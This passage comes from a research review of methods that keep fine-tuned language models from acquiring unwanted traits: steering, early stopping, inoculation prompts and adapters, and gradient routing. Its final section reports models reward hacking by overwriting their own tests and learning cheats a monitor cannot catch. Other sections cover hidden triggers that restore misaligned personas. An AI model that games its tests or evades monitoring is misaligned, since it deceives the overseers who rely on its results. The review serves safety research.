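Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a seemingly opposite approach, preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

To obtain an "evil" vector, Kaczér and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues' procedure. They had the model answer the same questions under an evil prompt and a helpful prompt, kept the answers that matched the prompts, and subtracted the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. During fine-tuning, each activation h at the chosen layer becomes

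h + αe

where e is the evil vector and α is the strength of the steering.

A model with one trainable number, w, shows why this can prevent the trait. Let w be the amount of the trait the trained weights produce, starting at 0. The model fits the training data best when the later layers receive an amount of 1. The table shows the value of w at the end of training under four interventions, all of which stop before testing.

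| During training | Later layers receive | Final w | Trait when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | w | 1 | 1 |
| Add the trait, strength 1 | w + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the trait, strength 1 | w − 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project the trait out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the added vector already supplies as much of the trait as the data require, so the weights have nothing to learn. With a strength of 5, w would fall to −4, and the tested model would move away from the trait. In the third row, the weights have to produce twice as much of the trait to offset the subtraction, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. Projection prevents the weights from learning the trait and gives them nothing to offset.

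A real model has many ways to fit its data, so it need not compensate so exactly. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering at strength 5 reduced general misalignment by an average of 97% in the 7-billion-weight model. The effect of steering on the narrow task depended heavily on the data. In the 32-billion-weight model, the share of harmful answers fell only from 56.7% to 46.3% for code, but from 64.3% to 3.2% for medicine.

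This difference fits Drake and Eberstadt's idea that harmful advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is. While the steering discourages an evil persona, a model can evidently still learn to write insecure code but has much more trouble learning to give bad medical advice. Alternatively, a steering strength of 5 may have pushed the model so far from the evil direction that it would avoid harmful advice on any subject. Testing weaker steering on the larger model would help separate these explanations.

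### When steering away makes a model worse

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction in three middle layers while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They calculated the direction from models trained on medical advice, and stopped subtracting it before testing. The table shows the share of all answers that were misaligned, from three seeds per model size.

| Steering during training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
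|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| Away from the persona, strength 4 | 49.7 | 28.4 |
| Along a random direction, strength 4 | 15.5–19.4 | 12.0 |

Steering away from the persona increased misalignment in every seed at both sizes. The random directions reduced it, so the increase was not a general effect of disturbing the activations.

The timing of the intervention also matters. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a 32-billion-parameter model after it had been trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left misalignment about the same. A direction can therefore contribute to misalignment in the finished model and still be a poor one to steer away from during training.

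Drake and Eberstadt think the effect of opposing the persona depends on the data. With insecure code, they think the persona is a shortcut, so blocking it makes the model learn the coding habit separately. With bad medical advice, they think the persona is part of a larger solution that training is already building, and the model compensates by moving further toward it.

They have some evidence that this larger solution uses many directions. When they kept only the strongest directions in the weight update from medical training, misalignment rose gradually as they restored more directions. Adding the persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code also did not increase misalignment, which was 0.50% with or without steering. But this second result is less surprising because preventative steering adds a vector during training to keep the weights from learning it.

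However, their two main tests differ in method as well as data. The insecure-code test used LoRA and projected the direction out, while the medical test used full fine-tuning and subtracted a vector. In the one-number model, projection prevents the trait and subtraction strengthens it, whatever the dataset. This could explain both results without any difference between a shortcut and a larger solution. Drake and Eberstadt describe the medical result as the mirror image of preventative steering.

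A better test would apply both interventions to both datasets. All the runs could use LoRA, since it misaligns Qwen2.5-32B on either one.

| Intervention and data | If the type of data matters | If the type of intervention matters |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, insecure code | Less misalignment | Less misalignment |
| Subtraction, insecure code | Less misalignment | More misalignment |
| Projection, medical advice | More misalignment, or no benefit | Less misalignment |
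| Subtraction, medical advice | More misalignment | More misalignment |

The middle two rows would distinguish the explanations. Both explanations could be partly right, and then projection might help with medical advice but less than with code. Repeating the medical runs with full fine-tuning would then show whether the training method matters too.

Until someone runs these tests, Drake and Eberstadt's results are a good reason not to subtract an unwanted direction during training, but a weaker reason not to project one out when the data contain openly harmful advice. Penalties can also backfire, as when the L2 penalty strengthened hidden preferences in subliminal learning.

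### Stopping early

Instead of choosing a direction, a developer can stop training before the trait appears. This works only if the model learns its task first.

When fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned, the model has usually learned nearly all of the task first. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven runs that ended in misalignment. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For example, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the coding task at step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. In the other two of the seven runs, the model had learned 75% and 87% by that checkpoint.

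Schreiber and Goldstein also tried prompts designed to bring out any remaining misalignment. The early-stopped DeepSeek model resisted these prompts about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. A model that shows no misalignment on ordinary prompts may therefore still have the trait in a form that is harder to trigger.

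Early stopping failed on medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless advice became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 38.6% of the task. No model could keep 90% of the task and avoid misalignment. The test may partly explain this result, because its questions about harm and human safety overlap with what reckless medical advice teaches directly.

Early stopping worked better on TruthfulQA, a test further from the training data that uses questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Seven of the 12 medical models also did worse on this test. Schreiber and Goldstein report early-stopping results for six cases, and in four of them the model could learn at least 90% of the medical task before its truthfulness fell. When models were trained on code, early stopping prevented the loss of truthfulness in 11 of 13 cases. In the other two,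 truthfulness fell before the model had learned more than 6% of the task, so stopping early would have left it with almost none of the skill.

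## Putting an unwanted trait into a prompt or weights that are later removed

Preventative steering uses a vector to produce an unwanted trait during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce it. A developer can do the same with a prompt or a second set of weights, then remove it after training.

The gradient shows why this could work. If we treat a training answer as a single choice to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −log p. The gradient of that loss with respect to the answer's score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. If the training answers are in Spanish and the model gives them a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.99. If a temporary instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the size falls to 0.1, and training moves the weights much less towards speaking Spanish.

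### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt to the training examples that told the model to show the unwanted trait, then left the prompt out when they tested the model. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rank-32 LoRA on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often the trained models showed only one of these two traits under two neutral test prompts.

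| Instruction during training | Capitalised English, "helpful assistant" prompt (%) | Uncapitalised Spanish, "helpful assistant" prompt (%) | Capitalised English, same prompt plus "Be concise" (%) | Uncapitalised Spanish, same prompt plus "Be concise" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speak Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Use capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

Every training answer showed both habits, but each inoculated model could learn one without the other. The result for the Spanish instruction more than doubled when the test prompt included "Be concise", so the effect of inoculation can depend heavily on the wording of the test prompt.

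The same method reduces emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 was much less misaligned after training on insecure code, on cheating at harmless tasks, or on odd tastes in art and music if the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It still showed the narrow habits it was trained on when tested without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt accounts for a bad character but not for particular security flaws.

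The effect of the prompt depends on its meaning. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors reduced misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish after earlier fine-tuning had taught the model that Bob speaks Spanish.

Drake and Eberstadt added inoculation to the rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code that had misaligned Qwen2.5-32B. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. A low-rank adapter can therefore learn from this data without taking on the misaligned persona, if the prompt already accounts for the insecure code. The rise in coherence doesn't show that the model still writes insecure code, because secure code can be coherent too. One of their five ordinary LoRA runs also produced only 0.1% misaligned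 answers, so a single result of zero could be partly luck. Tan and colleagues found a similar reduction in Qwen2.5-32B over three runs per setting.

Inoculation also showed promise against subliminal learning. Training GPT-4.1 on number lists from an owl-loving teacher model raised its rate of naming owls from about 10% to 25%, and training prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase. A prompt about loving birds did not prevent it, but one about hating owls did, which fits the earlier finding that students of cat-hating teachers also name cats more often.

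### When the trait comes back

If every training example includes the inoculation prompt, the data contain no examples of how the model should behave without it. The model could fit the data by showing the trait whenever the prompt has certain features. Tan and colleagues found signs of this when the test prompt "You write secure code" made some inoculated models misaligned again.

*Conditional misalignment* tested this defence and two other common ones: mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. In the table, the coding cue asks for answers as Python strings, and the teaching cue presents the question as part of preparing a class.

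| Training data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions (%) | Misaligned, with cue (%) | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | Coding |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | Coding |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 | Coding |
| Insecure code that the user requests for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 | Teaching |

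The third row is fairly reassuring because later training removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue. The fourth row matters for Drake and Eberstadt's result because their training prompt also gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Their model could therefore still be misaligned under a similar prompt, despite a rate of 0.0% on ordinary questions.

The triggers that inoculation prompts leave behind can be hard to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of the 90 examples, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting "an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when that prompt was present at test time, the rate was close to 100%, and even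 "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

Two changes to the training data reduced the misalignment that an inoculation prompt triggered after training. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under such a prompt, and when the same prompt was used later, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the false training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the training answers cut a similar rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

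These defences can still be worth using. Without a defence, GPT-4o trained on insecure code goes from 20% to 65% misalignment when given coding cues, so the 22.3% in the table is a large improvement.

### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt is text, so a user can type something like it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the unwanted trait into a LoRA adapter instead:

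1. They train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These examples come from a different source than the main training data.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model and train a new task adapter on data that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
3. They discard the inoculation adapter and use the model with the task adapter alone.

If U is the inoculation adapter's change to a weight matrix and T is the task adapter's, the layer computes

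during training: (W0 + U + T)h

when deployed: (W0 + T)h

Only T trains in the second step. Attaching U usually lowered the loss at the start of that step, as expected if U already accounts for part of the data.

Riché and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of traits.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
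| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
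| Gemma-2-27B, base model | Capital letters | Flattering agreement with the user |

In every case, the wanted trait also had to appear on new kinds of questions. This is a harder test than one that only requires preventing emergent misalignment, which a method could pass by stopping the model from generalising at all.

They also tested two gated versions. In the first, a small trained network uses each input to set a strength from 0 to 1 for each of the inoculation adapter's 32 directions. The second version also applies the corresponding direction of the task adapter at one minus that strength, so 0.3 for the inoculation direction means 0.7 for the task direction. The baselines were inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and a KL penalty on neutral text.

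To average over the nine cases, Riché and colleagues rescaled both traits so that the original model scores 0. A model trained on clean data scores 1 on the wanted trait, and a model trained on the mixed data with no defence scores 1 on the unwanted trait. The table ranks the methods on these averages, along with the backdoor results described below.

| Method | Unwanted trait suppressed | Wanted trait kept | Unexpected triggers |
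|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation adapter | Most strongly | Less than with prompting or steering | None found |
| First gated version | More than with steering | About as much as with steering | A few, weak |
| Second gated version | About as much as with steering | About as much as with no defence | Several, clear |
| Inoculation prompt | Less than with the plain adapter | About as much as with no defence | Many, strong |

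Concept ablation did worse than the adapters on average, and the KL penalty did worst. The KL penalty had worked well against emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but here it also restrained the trait the model was supposed to generalise.

The confidence intervals are too wide to establish how much better the adapters are than the best baselines, and the ranking varied between cases. The comparison somewhat favoured the baselines, because Riché and colleagues picked the best of several prompts, vectors or penalty strengths for the baselines but used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

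Adapters have a clearer advantage when no prompt can produce the trait. In the cipher task, each letter moves forward by 7 plus its position in the word, counting from 0, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The shift resets to 0 when it reaches 21. Llama couldn't apply this rule when instructed to, and inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

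Two controls support the explanation. A random adapter of the same size did about as well as no defence, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than one trained on that trait. But all these experiments also used LoRA to train the task, so it is still unclear whether a removable adapter would work as well when every original weight can change.

Riché and colleagues tested for backdoors in three cases where inoculation prompting creates unexpected triggers. They tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or referred to the training subject. The plain adapter added no new triggers. In two of the cases, an AI agent also searched for harmful behaviour in 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The worst prompts it found did not make the plain or first gated version significantly more misaligned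 than the original model.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since any search can miss a trigger. Even models trained on clean data could still show the unwanted trait when prompts openly asked for it, possibly because fine-tuning makes models less likely to refuse.

### Sending some examples to weights that will be deleted

Inoculation needs the trait to be in place before the main training begins. In gradient routing, the removable weights learn it during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave each example a mask that determines which parts of the network learn from it. In the simplest form, for an example x and a region R,

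change in the weights of R = −η × m(x, R) × gradient of the loss on x

where m(x, R) is 1 if the region should learn from the example and 0 if it should not. The setups in earlier sections fix one set of trainable weights for all the data, whereas here the set depends on the example.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the one-fifth of the stories that mentioned trees or forests. They added neurons to the model, directed the updates from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, this method raised the loss on tree stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

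This explanation is called absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features about trees in the extra neurons. Those features are also active on unlabelled tree stories, where they reduce the error and leave less for the other weights to learn. The extra neurons then serve the same purpose as an inoculation adapter, and the labelled examples are needed only to start the process.

Loss on the other stories rose, and it rose more when more data was routed. In a larger model, 20 words related to virology were routed to a set of neurons, which were then deleted. This raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on hazardous biology text. After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on hazardous biology text. The deletion therefore did lasting damage mainly to the biology knowledge, but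 the model was not usable without the repair.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this drawback by switching off the removable region on some examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the final model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

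They also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general subjects, its loss on biology was higher than that of models trained without the biology articles. The method used about 5–6% more computing. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same number as after strict data filtering. After a standard unlearning method, it took 50.

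*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Training on text about a hazardous subject updates only the routers and certain removable experts, and the routers cannot send ordinary text to those experts.

### Routing when the labels have blind spots

These experiments remove knowledge, mostly from models trained from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reward hacking (earning reward by cheating), a propensity that appears in fine-tuning.

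In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number. The model also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or substituting an easier problem. A monitor detected only the always-passing tests.

The GRAFT method adds two small adapters to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor catches the model cheating, that attempt updates only the adapter to be deleted. All other attempts update both. The model also trains on a separate set of coding problems with only the adapter to be kept switched on.

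| Training | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| No defence | Most attempts |
| Lower reward when the monitor catches cheating | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| Two adapters without routing, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Nearly 0% |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor could not detect, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so cheating that the monitor catches still earns reward while the second adapter is attached. Training therefore adds no incentive to find a hidden method, and the hidden methods stayed at or below their starting rates. The third row shows that deleting an adapter removes the cheating only if the routing has first put it there.

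The model trained with GRAFT learned the intended skill. After deletion, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. Models trained with inoculation prompting or preventative steering still cheated sometimes and scored lower than GRAFT on these problems. But when only half of the training problems allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

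Ward and colleagues also used routing when they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, with supervised learning, on coding transcripts that contained cheating. The model solved as many tasks as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and it never cheated, even under prompts designed to make it do so.
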